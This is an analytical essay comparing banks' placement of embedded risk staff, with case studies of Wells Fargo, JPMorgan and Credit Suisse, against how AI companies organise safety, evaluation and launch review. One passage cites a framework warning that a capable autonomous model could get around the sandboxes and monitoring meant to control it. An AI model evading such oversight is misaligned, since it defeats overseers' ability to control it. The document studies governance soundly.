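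Even a rule that clearly covered the tester would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the bank bases her bonus on the quality of her testing instead of on payments profits, but the head of payments judges that quality. The head of payments can still reduce her bonus by writing that she "needs to be more commercial". To protect the tester, the bank has to change who rates her as well as what the rating measures.

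### Why supervisors disagree

Risk.net's *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence* reports that some banks say the 1.5 line responds faster to risk, but supervisors are still divided. The second line often has to deal with the results of poor decisions the business made months or years earlier. A control specialist who hears on Monday that engineers will change the payments software on Friday can ask for a test first, but a risk officer who reads about it in next month's committee papers will be too late to ask.

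The disagreement probably depends on whether the unit adds to the second line or replaces part of it. If a bank adds a fast but partial check and keeps its second line at full strength, a supervisor has little reason to object. Another bank may describe the unit's work as oversight and shrink its risk function, which leaves fewer people who can safely disagree with the business. Both banks could have identical control units, so a supervisor has to look at the second line as well.

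Existing rules are compatible with both views. The Basel Committee's 2011 principles, as quoted in the Risk.net editorial *The three lines of defence*, state that "the degree of formality" in applying the model "will vary" with a bank's size, complexity and risks. The OCC's standards allow banks to have a unit like line 1.5 but not to count it as the second line.

The same editorial argues that regulators have become too prescriptive. It cites a warning from the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, that this encourages firms to focus on style over substance. A bank can satisfy a rule about its organisation chart without improving anything. But the Basel Committee found misplaced responsibilities in 2014, which suggests that some banks would use extra freedom badly. A supervisor could reasonably let banks choose their structure but insist on knowing who can edit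 a finding, who decides the tester's pay and who can stop the activity.

### Assessing the safeguards

A bank that keeps the solid line in the business can still limit the head of payments' power over the tester, for example by requiring the second line's consent to appointments and pay. This reduces *k*, the share of the gain from silence that can reach the tester as favours. If *k* falls from 30% to 10%, the $100,000 gain yields only $10,000 in favours. The expected cost of discovery offsets $8,000 of that, so honest reporting needs to be worth only $2,000 to the tester to offset the rest.

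The risk function's consent is most useful when it covers decisions that hurt an employee. If the risk function approves only new appointments, the head of payments can hire an outspoken tester and give her a poor rating a year later. The bank should therefore also require consent for low ratings, bonus cuts, transfers and dismissals. The risk function will need its own evidence, such as the results of its repeat tests, because it sees the tester much less often than her manager does and will otherwise tend to accept the manager's opinion.

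Consent can't prevent every favour. If the tester hopes to run part of the payments business one day, the head of payments can help her without changing her rating or pay. Consent also gives the tester something closer to two bosses, which makes the survey of controllers relevant again. The bank can reduce confusion by writing down which manager decides each matter before a dispute arises.

Another safeguard is to rotate testers to a different business every few years. A tester who will soon leave the payments business has less to gain from pleasing its managers, and her successor may notice problems she had come to accept. But each move loses knowledge that the newcomer needs time to rebuild. If ten testers each move every three years, about 3.3 arrive each year. If each newcomer is half as productive as usual for six months, the unit loses about 0.8 of a person's work a year, or 8% of its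 capacity. The loss of trust may be worse, since clerks will be less willing to describe their workarounds to somebody they have just met.

Rotation fails if the head of payments has a say in where the tester goes next. The risk function could choose the next post, or at least approve it. It could also rotate only some of the team, so that somebody always knows how the payments process works in practice.

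Direct escalation lets a tester take a finding to the chief risk officer or internal audit without her manager's permission. Many testers would hesitate to use it. If only one tester has done so in ten years, everyone in the business will know who she is, and the next tester will consider how she was treated before escalating a finding.

When escalation is automatic and routine, it doesn't single anyone out or make the staff who use it look disloyal. The system could copy every draft finding rated "high" to the risk function, along with any later change to the rating. Kaplan and Mikes found a related arrangement at the IT company Infosys, where specialised risk teams worked with local businesses and passed exceptions to a central team. For example, a request to give a risky customer longer to pay could go to the central team for review.

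The bank should limit what it copies to the risk function. If the risk function receives every email and meeting note, the head of payments has good reason to stop confiding in her control specialists, as the model of friendly boards predicts. Test results, ratings and missed tests are records of what happened and should go to the risk function automatically. A manager's early worry about a process can stay in the unit while the unit investigates, but the unit should have a deadline for reporting the worry if it turns out to be justified.

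Escalation also works only if whoever receives the report can act on it. Suppose the tester sends her March finding to the risk function on the day she confirms it, but only the head of payments can hold back amended payments. The risk function can only object while more of them leave the bank. It would have more power if it could immediately require a second approval for every amended payment, and the head of payments had to ask the chief executive to lift the requirement.

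## Bank failures in which embedded risk staff did not stop the loss

Between 2013 and 2015, the chief risk officer of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had limited authority over the division that ran the branches, where employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. He depended on the division's own risk officer to tell him what was happening there. Embedded risk staff also failed to prevent losses of several billion dollars at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and at Credit Suisse in 2021.

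Investigators have described all three failures in unusual detail. The independent risk function also failed in all three cases, and the embedded staff failed for different reasons, so these cases do not show that risk staff should never work inside the business.

### Wells Fargo: keeping the numbers from the board

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, set sales goals for accounts, cards and other products. Its leaders often expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees who fell short could lose their jobs, and some employees opened accounts without customers' permission to meet their goals.

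The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned. Their lawyers carried out 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

Wells Fargo let its divisions run many of their own control functions. Each division had risk managers who took the lead in assessing its risks and answered mainly to its head. In the Community Bank, the group risk officer was Claudia Russ Anderson and the head was Carrie Tolstedt.

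The report finds that Tolstedt and her group risk officer failed to escalate the problem and worked to stop others from escalating it. They kept the board from learning how many employees the division had dismissed for improper sales. The directors think the two probably wanted freedom to fix the problem in their own way and did not mean to encourage misconduct. The model of friendly boards assumes the same desire for control.

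The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank, but the presentation it received in May 2015 mentioned only 230, far fewer than the total. A year later, directors received accurate figures of 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015, which suggested that dismissals were falling. But the division dismissed 483 people in the first five months of 2016, a rate of about 1,160 a year. The board learned only in September 2016, from settlements with the authorities, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since the start of 2011.

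Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, ran a central function that the bank had started to expand in 2013. According to the report, he could do little more than "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt. He also relied on her risk officer, which made it harder for him to see how serious the problem was.

But the Community Bank also tracked its "funding rate", the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and by September 2012 it was about 71% in Florida. From 2008 it also dipped every January, when the division ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets. Customers may leave an account empty for many reasons, but an analyst who compared the rate across regions and months would have had good grounds to ask whether customers had wanted these accounts.

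Human resources had records of dismissals but no way to combine them into a report on sales practices. Employment lawyers saw the pattern and tried to address it through committees, while their senior colleagues focused on individual lawsuits. The auditors checked controls and found most of them effective. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for risk professionals, points out that the auditors rated the Community Bank's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014 and "satisfactory" as late as March 2016. They based the "strong" ratings partly on the stature of the division's embedded risk team.

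Senior regional leaders in the Community Bank did tell their superiors that the goals were unrealistic and produced accounts that customers neither needed nor used. They had careers to lose, as Russ Anderson did, so the fact that she worked for Tolstedt can't fully explain why, as risk officer, she helped to keep the problem inside the unit.

### Penalties on the risk officers

Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in the September 2016 settlements and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations. Its board took back or withheld more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. In February 2017 it dismissed Russ Anderson and three other current or former Community Bank managers for cause. They lost their unvested shares, outstanding options and 2016 bonuses, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Wells Fargo fires four executives during investigation* (2017).

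The OCC also pursued individuals. In January 2025 it banned Russ Anderson from banking and ordered her to pay $10 million. It ordered the bank's former chief auditor, David Julian, to pay $7 million, and Paul McLinko, an audit executive, to pay $1.5 million. All three had contested the charges and could appeal to a federal court, so the amounts they finally paid may differ. Loughlin had settled in 2020 for $1.25 million.

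These penalties show that a regulator may hold risk staff personally responsible in every line, including an embedded risk officer whose boss set the sales goals. The size of the penalties is a poor basis for ranking the three lines, because Loughlin settled early and the others did not, and early settlement usually makes a large difference to the penalty.

Such a penalty raises the expected cost of silence, the *q* × *P* in the condition for honest reporting. But if an embedded risk officer thinks there is a 1% chance that a regulator will one day fine her $10 million, that expected cost is only $100,000. A head of business can affect her pay by that amount in a single good year, and any fine may come a decade later.

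### What centralisation changed

Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk function in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The directors concluded that "a strong centralized risk function is most suited to the effective management of risk" and admitted that they should have acted sooner.

Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the Wells Fargo report largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal. The report does say that the board should have demanded detailed plans and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. But directors who investigate a failure have reason to blame the organisation's structure rather than their own supervision of the chief executive. When the Wells Fargo board asked for the total number of dismissals, it accepted 230 as the answer, and it might have done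 so under any structure.

Centralisation did not quickly repair the bank either. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing until it improved its governance and controls, and did not lift the restriction until June 2025. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded in a report that the management and board in place after the scandal had failed to repair the damage and had neglected common risk management practices. New reporting lines can quickly remove a division's power over its risk staff, but the central function still needs people who know what to look for and executives who will act on what they find.

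### JPMorgan: limits that nobody enforced

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

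On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. The total eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

The CIO had its own risk managers. Their head, Peter Weiland, in practice answered to Ina Drew, who ran the office. In mid-January 2012 the bank appointed Irvin Goldman as the CIO's new chief risk officer, above Weiland, according to Fox Business' *Risk manager from JPMorgan's CIO is gone from bank*. Goldman also formally reported to the bank's chief risk officer. He had little experience in risk management and was still learning the job while the traders built up the position. He left the post in May.

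These risk managers had many warnings. According to the Senate report, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, about four times per trading day. Traders and risk managers disputed the measurements, ignored the breaches or raised the limits. People who see several warnings a day and nothing happen are unlikely to be alarmed by another.

The bank's own management task force, which reported in January 2013, also found that the embedded team was weak, with too few staff, some of whom lacked the necessary skills. The CIO's risk committee rarely met and had no regular members from outside the office. Some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to ask hard questions or criticise a trading strategy.

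Finance had a similar problem, because the CIO's finance chief had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief financial officer. In 2013 the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, found that some first-quarter losses had gone undetected partly because the function that should have checked the traders' valuations was ineffective. The bank had told investors in May 2012 that its controls over public financial reporting were working.

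### The mistake in the risk model

JPMorgan's independent staff had a chance to stop one of the worst errors. Banks estimate possible trading losses with value at risk (VaR), an amount that daily losses should exceed only on a small share of days, such as one in twenty. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its VaR limit, which pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior executives outside the CIO, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit increase.

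The CIO then adopted a new VaR model that one of its own staff had designed. The model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The task force later found that the model relied on data copied by hand into spreadsheets, and that one calculation contained a basic error. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average.

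If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the difference is 4 and the average is 102, so dividing by the average gives a change of about 3.9%. Dividing by the sum, 204, gives only about 2%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halves every change and makes the market look half as volatile as it is.

JPMorgan's model reviewers, who worked outside the CIO, had approved the model. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because the CIO wanted the model quickly, and that they may have been too willing to overlook its operational flaws. They had the independence that the CIO's risk managers lacked, but they did not find the mistake, which a second test would catch only if the tester recalculated the figures.

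### Who investigates the investigators

Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's work an "inside job". JPMorgan employees wrote it, and they reported on page 8 that they agreed with Dimon about his responsibility. The criticism is fair, although the task force did say Dimon could have more thoroughly tested what people told him about the losses.

The findings about embedded risk staff are easier to trust because the Senate subcommittee, which had no reason to protect Dimon, also described weak risk management and ignored limits. The task force also criticised the central risk function, which it would not have done if it had wanted to blame only the CIO. An early version of its conclusions, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), is vaguer. It says the CIO showed poor judgement and escalated problems poorly, and that scrutiny of the portfolio had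 not kept up with its growing complexity.

American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013. The bank had already replaced the CIO's leaders, strengthened the office's risk staff and their ties to the central risk function, and added people from outside the office to its risk committee. In January 2013 the bank accepted orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC to correct the weaknesses, and it told investors that many of the required actions matched its own recommendations. Weiland left the bank.

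### Credit Suisse: a margin increase that never came

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had an embedded team that resembled a business control unit more closely than either of the American examples did. The team, Prime Services Risk, was part of the prime brokerage business, which lent money to investment funds and traded on their behalf. It belonged to the first line and reported to the business's management. A separate credit risk department formed the second line.

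One client was Archegos, which invested the personal fortune of the trader Bill Hwang. It used swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos if certain shares rose and Archegos paid the bank if they fell. The bank bought the shares itself to offset what it would owe if they rose. If the shares collapsed and Archegos could not pay, the bank would have to sell them at a loss.

The bank protected itself by collecting a margin, or deposit, from Archegos. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a special committee of the board, Archegos asked in 2019 to cut the margin on its swaps from roughly 20% to a flat 7.5%. The embedded team agreed, and in return the bank gained the right to raise the margin at three days' notice.

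On a $100 million bet, the change reduced the deposit from $20 million to $7.5 million. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars when share prices rose, so it covered a smaller percentage fall. If the shares rose in value to $150 million, Credit Suisse paid Archegos its $50 million gain and still held $7.5 million, enough to cover a fall of only 5%.

The embedded team and the credit risk department both knew that Archegos was over its limits. By April 2020, one measure of the bank's potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit. In September, a committee that included senior business and risk staff discussed Archegos but did not decide when the client would have to provide more margin.

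In February 2021 the embedded team finally proposed margins that would rise with the risk, which would have required more than $1 billion in extra deposits from Archegos. An analyst sent the proposal to Archegos, which put off discussing it. When he followed up in early March, his contact had not read it. The bank did not use its right to impose higher margins at three days' notice. In the two weeks before Archegos defaulted, the bank paid it about $2.4 billion, mostly gains on the swaps.

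Several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply in the last week of March, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

The team's leader had come from sales, where he had dealt with Archegos, and had little background in risk. His team was therefore closer to the business than its position on the organization chart suggests. The team understood the problem well enough to propose the right solution, but it treated the client's agreement as necessary when the contract did not require it.

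The second line also failed to stop the loss, although its credit risk staff worked outside the business. They set limits on Archegos and watched the client exceed them for months. Some raised concerns, but nobody with the power to force a decision used it. The group's chief risk officer and the head of the investment bank apparently did not understand the size of the exposure until the final week. Paul, Weiss found no fraud by bank employees. It blamed a failure to manage the business and an unwillingness in both lines to enforce the bank's existing rules.

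Credit Suisse imposed financial penalties totaling about $70 million on 23 people and dismissed nine of them. It announced in November 2021 that it would leave most of its prime brokerage business, so nobody learned whether a different structure would have worked there. In 2023, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse, American and British regulators imposed fines of $268.5 million and £87 million over Archegos.

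### Commonwealth Bank's weak voice of risk

Risk staff at Commonwealth Bank of Australia lost influence even though the bank had no single dramatic loss. In 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the country's banks, appointed a panel to examine the bank after several scandals, including failures to report large cash deposits to the agency that tracks money laundering. The panel's final report in 2018 said that years of financial success had made the bank complacent, and that finance had more influence on its decisions than risk staff or customers did.

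The panel thought the bank's system for managing operational risk worked better on paper than in practice, and that its compliance function was immature and short of resources. The regulator made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it improved. Moving risk staff out of the business and into the independent compliance function would have put them in a department that also struggled to influence decisions.

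### Did embedding cause the failures?

Embedding risk staff in a business unit makes some causes of failure more likely than others. An embedded officer should have good information but may be reluctant to object. A case in which the staff lacked basic skill is therefore weak evidence about whether to embed them.

| Case | Did embedded staff have the information? | Could they act on it? | Did they have the skill? | Did they object? | What did the second line do? |
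|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Yes | They could have told the board | Probably | The group risk officer impeded escalation | Tried to persuade, but lacked authority and a full picture |
| JPMorgan | Yes, though the new model understated the risk | They could have escalated the breaches | Often not | Too weakly to matter | Approved the flawed model and a higher limit |
| Credit Suisse | Yes | The contract allowed the bank to demand more margin | Not enough at the top of the team | They made a proposal but did not insist | Watched the limits without enforcing them |

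Wells Fargo is the strongest case for blaming the embedding of risk staff. The group risk officer answered mainly to the person whose sales goals were causing the harm, and she helped keep information from people outside the business unit. If she had worked for Loughlin, he could have ordered her to provide the dismissal figures and replaced her if she refused. But he still could not have changed the sales goals, and their main defender was the bank's chief executive, John Stumpf.

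Changing the formal reporting line would probably have achieved less at JPMorgan. Goldman already formally reported to the bank's chief risk officer while the position grew, but that did not give him more experience or make his staff feel able to object. A more independent embedded team might have challenged the higher limits, but it would have been arguing with executives outside the CIO who had approved one of them.

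At Credit Suisse, embedding probably explains why the team was patient with a client its leader used to serve. It does not explain the behaviour of the credit risk department, which saw the same breaches and had the reporting line that critics of line 1.5 recommend. The shared weakness was that exceeding a limit had no automatic consequence. If the margin had risen without anyone's approval after ten days over the limit, the embedded team would not have needed courage to raise it, and the second line would have had to act only on requests for exceptions.

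These cases are evidence against relying on embedded staff alone, and against letting them be the second line's only source of information. They do not show that the banks would have lost less without embedded staff. At Credit Suisse, a central credit officer with no embedded colleagues would have known less about Archegos, but the officers who did know about it failed to stop the loss.

### The losses that leave no report

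The cases also come from a biased sample. A law firm may search 35 million documents after a failure, but nobody commissions an investigation when a risk officer persuades a trader to sell in time. The public therefore learns about embedded risk staff mostly from the failures they did not prevent.

Looking only at disasters can make a useful arrangement look harmful. Suppose 900 of 1,000 risky businesses have embedded risk teams and 100 do not, and that the teams halve the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. On average, nine businesses with teams and two without will have a disaster. If each disaster produces a report, 82% of the reports will describe an embedded team that failed, even though every business is safer with one.

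In general, let *e* be the share of businesses with embedded teams, *f₁* their failure rate, and *f₀* the failure rate of the rest. The share of failures that involve an embedded team is

*e* × *f₁* / (*e* × *f₁* + (1 − *e*) × *f₀*).

Whether the teams help depends on how *f₁* compares with *f₀*. Failure reports can provide at most the share, and the teams' effect can't be inferred from the share without *e*, for which nobody has good figures.

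A similar bias affects warnings. The 330 limit breaches at JPMorgan look damning because a large loss followed. If other trading offices also had hundreds of breaches that year and lost nothing, a risk manager might reasonably have paid little attention to the CIO's. The Senate report can show that the CIO ignored its limits, but judging how much warning the breaches gave would require the same count for offices that had no large loss.

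Archegos was a client of several banks at the same time, which makes it possible to compare their losses. Nomura reported losing about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $911 million and UBS $861 million, while Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported no loss. But the banks had positions of different sizes, demanded different margins and sold at different speeds, so the losses alone don't show how much their in-business risk teams mattered. Nobody has published a comparison of how those teams worked, and without one, Credit Suisse's experience can't show whether its team was worse than having none.

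Few successes are on record, and they tend to be less well documented than the failures. The clearest example involving embedded risk managers is the redesign of trades at JP Morgan Private Bank, but the account came from one of those managers, and nobody knows what the original trades would have lost.

Goldman Sachs had a better-known success in December 2006. *Risk Mismanagement* (Joe Nocera, *New York Times Magazine*, 2009) reports that after the bank's mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row, the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting, and the bank decided to reduce its exposure before the housing market collapsed. The daily figures that prompted the meeting came from control staff who were independent of the traders, so the case is better evidence for frequent reporting and senior attention than for embedding risk staff in business units.

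After 2013, Wells Fargo's Community Bank and central control functions devoted more staff and attention to the problem of improper sales. The bank's own data show that allegations of such sales then fell, and that by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. But sales goals were also growing more slowly, which may have helped more than the extra monitoring. Nobody can separate the two effects, because the bank introduced both changes in the same branches at about the same time.

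Banks could collect better evidence by recording the decisions that embedded staff changed. For each trade that a risk manager persuaded a trader to shrink, the bank could later calculate what the original trade would have earned or lost. It would have to count the profits she reduced as well as the losses she prevented, and somebody outside her team would have to choose which trades to include.

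## Where AI companies place their safety staff

AI companies also have to decide how close the people who test a product should be to the people who build it. Most do not call their safety teams "line 1.5", so the comparison with banks is only an analytical aid for identifying who owns a risk, who can object and who decides, whatever their titles.

### The lines in an AI company

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks. An evaluator, whose job is to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, finds that the model refuses a direct request to help break into a power company's network but helps if the user spreads the request over ten messages.

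The research lead in charge of training the model is the closest equivalent to a bank's risk owner, because she chose the training methods and can change them. If the evaluator reports to her, he is in much the same position as the control tester who reports to the head of payments. If he works beside her team but reports to the head of a separate risk department, he resembles embedded second-line staff.

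| Role at a bank | Nearest equivalent at an AI company | Likely task after the evaluator's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Research lead, joined by the head of product once customers use the model | Decide whether to retrain the model, delay it or accept the risk |
| Business control unit | Safety researchers and evaluators who report to research managers | Measure how often the trick works and propose a repair |
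| Independent risk function | A risk team or launch review body outside research and product | Question the evidence, and recommend or require a delay |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check that the tests and the review took place as promised |

The table fits evaluators better than it fits many other safety researchers. A researcher who invents a training method that makes models refuse split-up requests is improving the product, as the engineers did when they changed the payments software. If she then tests whether her method works, the company needs someone else to repeat the test.

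Companies use the word "safety" for both jobs, and for others. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, and research teams that tried to make models reliable and keep them following human intent. Its platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored how people used the models and acted against violations. A bank would probably split the platform safety teams' work, with the second line writing the rules and the first line enforcing them day to day.

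### Schuett's proposal

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) set out one of the earliest detailed plans for applying the three lines to AI companies. Schuett found no sign in public documents that big technology companies or AI research labs used the model. By contrast, in a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisations had adopted it, rising to 96% among financial institutions.

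Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line. He advises giving final responsibility to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, rather than dividing it between several. The second line would be the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, and the third would be internal audit. Most big technology companies already had internal auditors, who paid little attention to AI's effects on society, so these companies needed to include AI in their audits. Smaller labs usually had no internal auditors and needed to create an internal audit team.

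He writes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could take on second-line duties, but that companies should "arguably" avoid giving them any. He adds that, in practice, such teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management.

This advice leaves a gap in skills. According to Schuett, risk teams at big technology companies mostly dealt with lawsuits and reputation, and the labs usually had no risk team. A compliance officer might never think to test a model by spreading a request over ten messages. A company could still follow his advice by having the risk team choose the tests and the safety researchers run them, but the risk team would have to know enough to choose the right ones.

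Schuett admits that his case is theoretical. He found no high-quality study in any industry of whether the three lines reduce risk, and he thinks results from banks might not apply to companies built around research.

He also cares less about duplication than banks do, and argues that when the risk is catastrophic, companies should accept too much coverage to avoid gaps. A third round of tests costs too much for most payment controls, but it would be worth the money if it found a flaw that could help somebody shut down a power grid.

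### Review bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since set up some of the structure that Schuett proposed, under other names. In December 2023 it adopted a framework for catastrophic risks that created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. In May 2024 it added a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's leaders. He therefore helped oversee his own management team's decisions until he left the committee that September.

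Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The group therefore does second-line work but cannot stop a launch on its own. Because its members are leaders from across the company, some may also run teams that want the launch to go ahead.

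By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. A bank's risk function would want a list of the decisions it must review. Without one, a research manager who expects an awkward discussion has some room to decide that a case does not need the group's review.

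Anthropic has relied more on one named person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025, this officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that elects some of the directors. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about any that created a material risk.

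In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Few people could understand the models better or get the chief executive's attention more easily. But Kaplan might have to object to work he had directed himself. This is like a bank having its head of payments approve changes to the payment limits. The duty to inform the board and the trust partly addresses this conflict, because outsiders see the evidence before the model is released.

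Most AI developers with a published safety policy promise some kind of oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists "accountability" among the common elements, meaning an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company can keep such a promise under many reporting structures, including one in which every safety researcher works for the head of research.

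### Four roles in the EU code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. The chapter divides responsibility for these risks into four roles:

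- oversight, which belongs to a board committee or another independent body;
- ownership, which belongs to the executives who run research or product development;
- support and monitoring, which belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance, which belongs to a head of internal audit or somebody similar, with outside help where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board above it, though the code does not use the name. A company may divide the work differently to suit its structure. A company that follows the pattern above is presumed to have met this part of its commitments under the code, but only if the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development.

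That condition applies only to the executive, so safety researchers can sit with the people who train the model as long as somebody outside research monitors the whole process. The code therefore allows a line 1.5 but, like the American standards for large banks, does not let it replace the second line.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the code and also covers its duties under a California law. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Many accidents that matter under the laws would fall below that threshold, and someone at the company has to be responsible for them too.

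### OpenAI moves safety into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams and part of its research under one leader, Mia Glaese. She had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

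Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted that work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". In the evaluator example, this structure would let one executive tell the training team to fix the split-request problem the same week, without negotiating with another department.

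The drawback is that this executive also answers for research. If the fix would delay the model by two weeks, she weighs the delay against the risk herself, and the people above her may hear only her conclusion. If safety and research had separate leaders of equal rank, they would take any disagreement they could not settle to someone more senior, who would hear both sides. Shorter release cycles make the problem worse, because a two-week delay is 4% of a one-year cycle but half of a four-week one.

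It is harder to say how much independence the safety teams lost. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If the first arrangement was still in place, the teams had little separate reporting line left to lose. Glaese had also led alignment research, the work of making models do what people intend, so she knew more about the risks than the former salesman who ran Credit Suisse's embedded team.

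The new structure also raises a difficulty under the EU code, because OpenAI gets the benefit of the code's presumption only if its executive for support and monitoring does not run research. Glaese's title alone is not enough to tell whether the company meets this condition, since it can give that role to another executive. But it would then need to make sure that executive hears about the evaluator's finding from somebody other than Glaese.

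### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Nobody seemed to have lost a job. Constantin thought the important change was that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more.

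OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (Constantin's publication) and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At the time, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

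The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists who each look after one kind of risk. They disagree about whether these specialists still form a team, and a few research leaders who share a boss could reasonably be described either way.

The practical issue is who combines the separate assessments. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control other risks, so a cyber specialist might find something that undermines the biology specialist's safeguards. If Jain has the time and staff to connect such findings, little may have changed. But if each specialist clears a model separately and she only collects the results, the company has lost a useful way to connect findings, even if the team still formally exists.

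Outsiders cannot easily check which of these is closer to the truth, and job titles don't help much. OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety" in August, yet Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* describes David Robinson, who left in October, as the head of the safety department. OpenAI could clear up much of the confusion by saying publicly who combines the assessments and who reads the result before a launch.

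### Google moves responsibility staff away from research

Google moved a different group of staff in the opposite direction. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in late August that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move in early September from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to global affairs, the department that deals with governments and public policy.

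Some people inside the company feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower charity Blueprint for Free Speech, also lists loss of access among the fears. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile*, Google's internal email presented the move as a reorganisation, with no sign of job cuts. The team would keep its focus on the risks and social effects of AI.

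Even with all 90 people kept, the team could lose access to information. If a member used to hear about a model's weaknesses over lunch with the people training it, she may now have to send a request and wait. The loss could be small if Google gives the team a right to test every model before launch and see the training team's results, or large if she depends on what the researchers choose to send her.

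A team could lose independence by moving from the department that builds the models to global affairs, which has its own interest in what the team finds. Global affairs staff have to explain and defend Google's models to governments, and an evaluator who reports a serious weakness could make that work harder. The equivalent for a bank would be to move the payment testers out of payments and put them under the head of government relations. Few supervisors would call the testers a second line, even though the head of payments would no longer set their bonuses.

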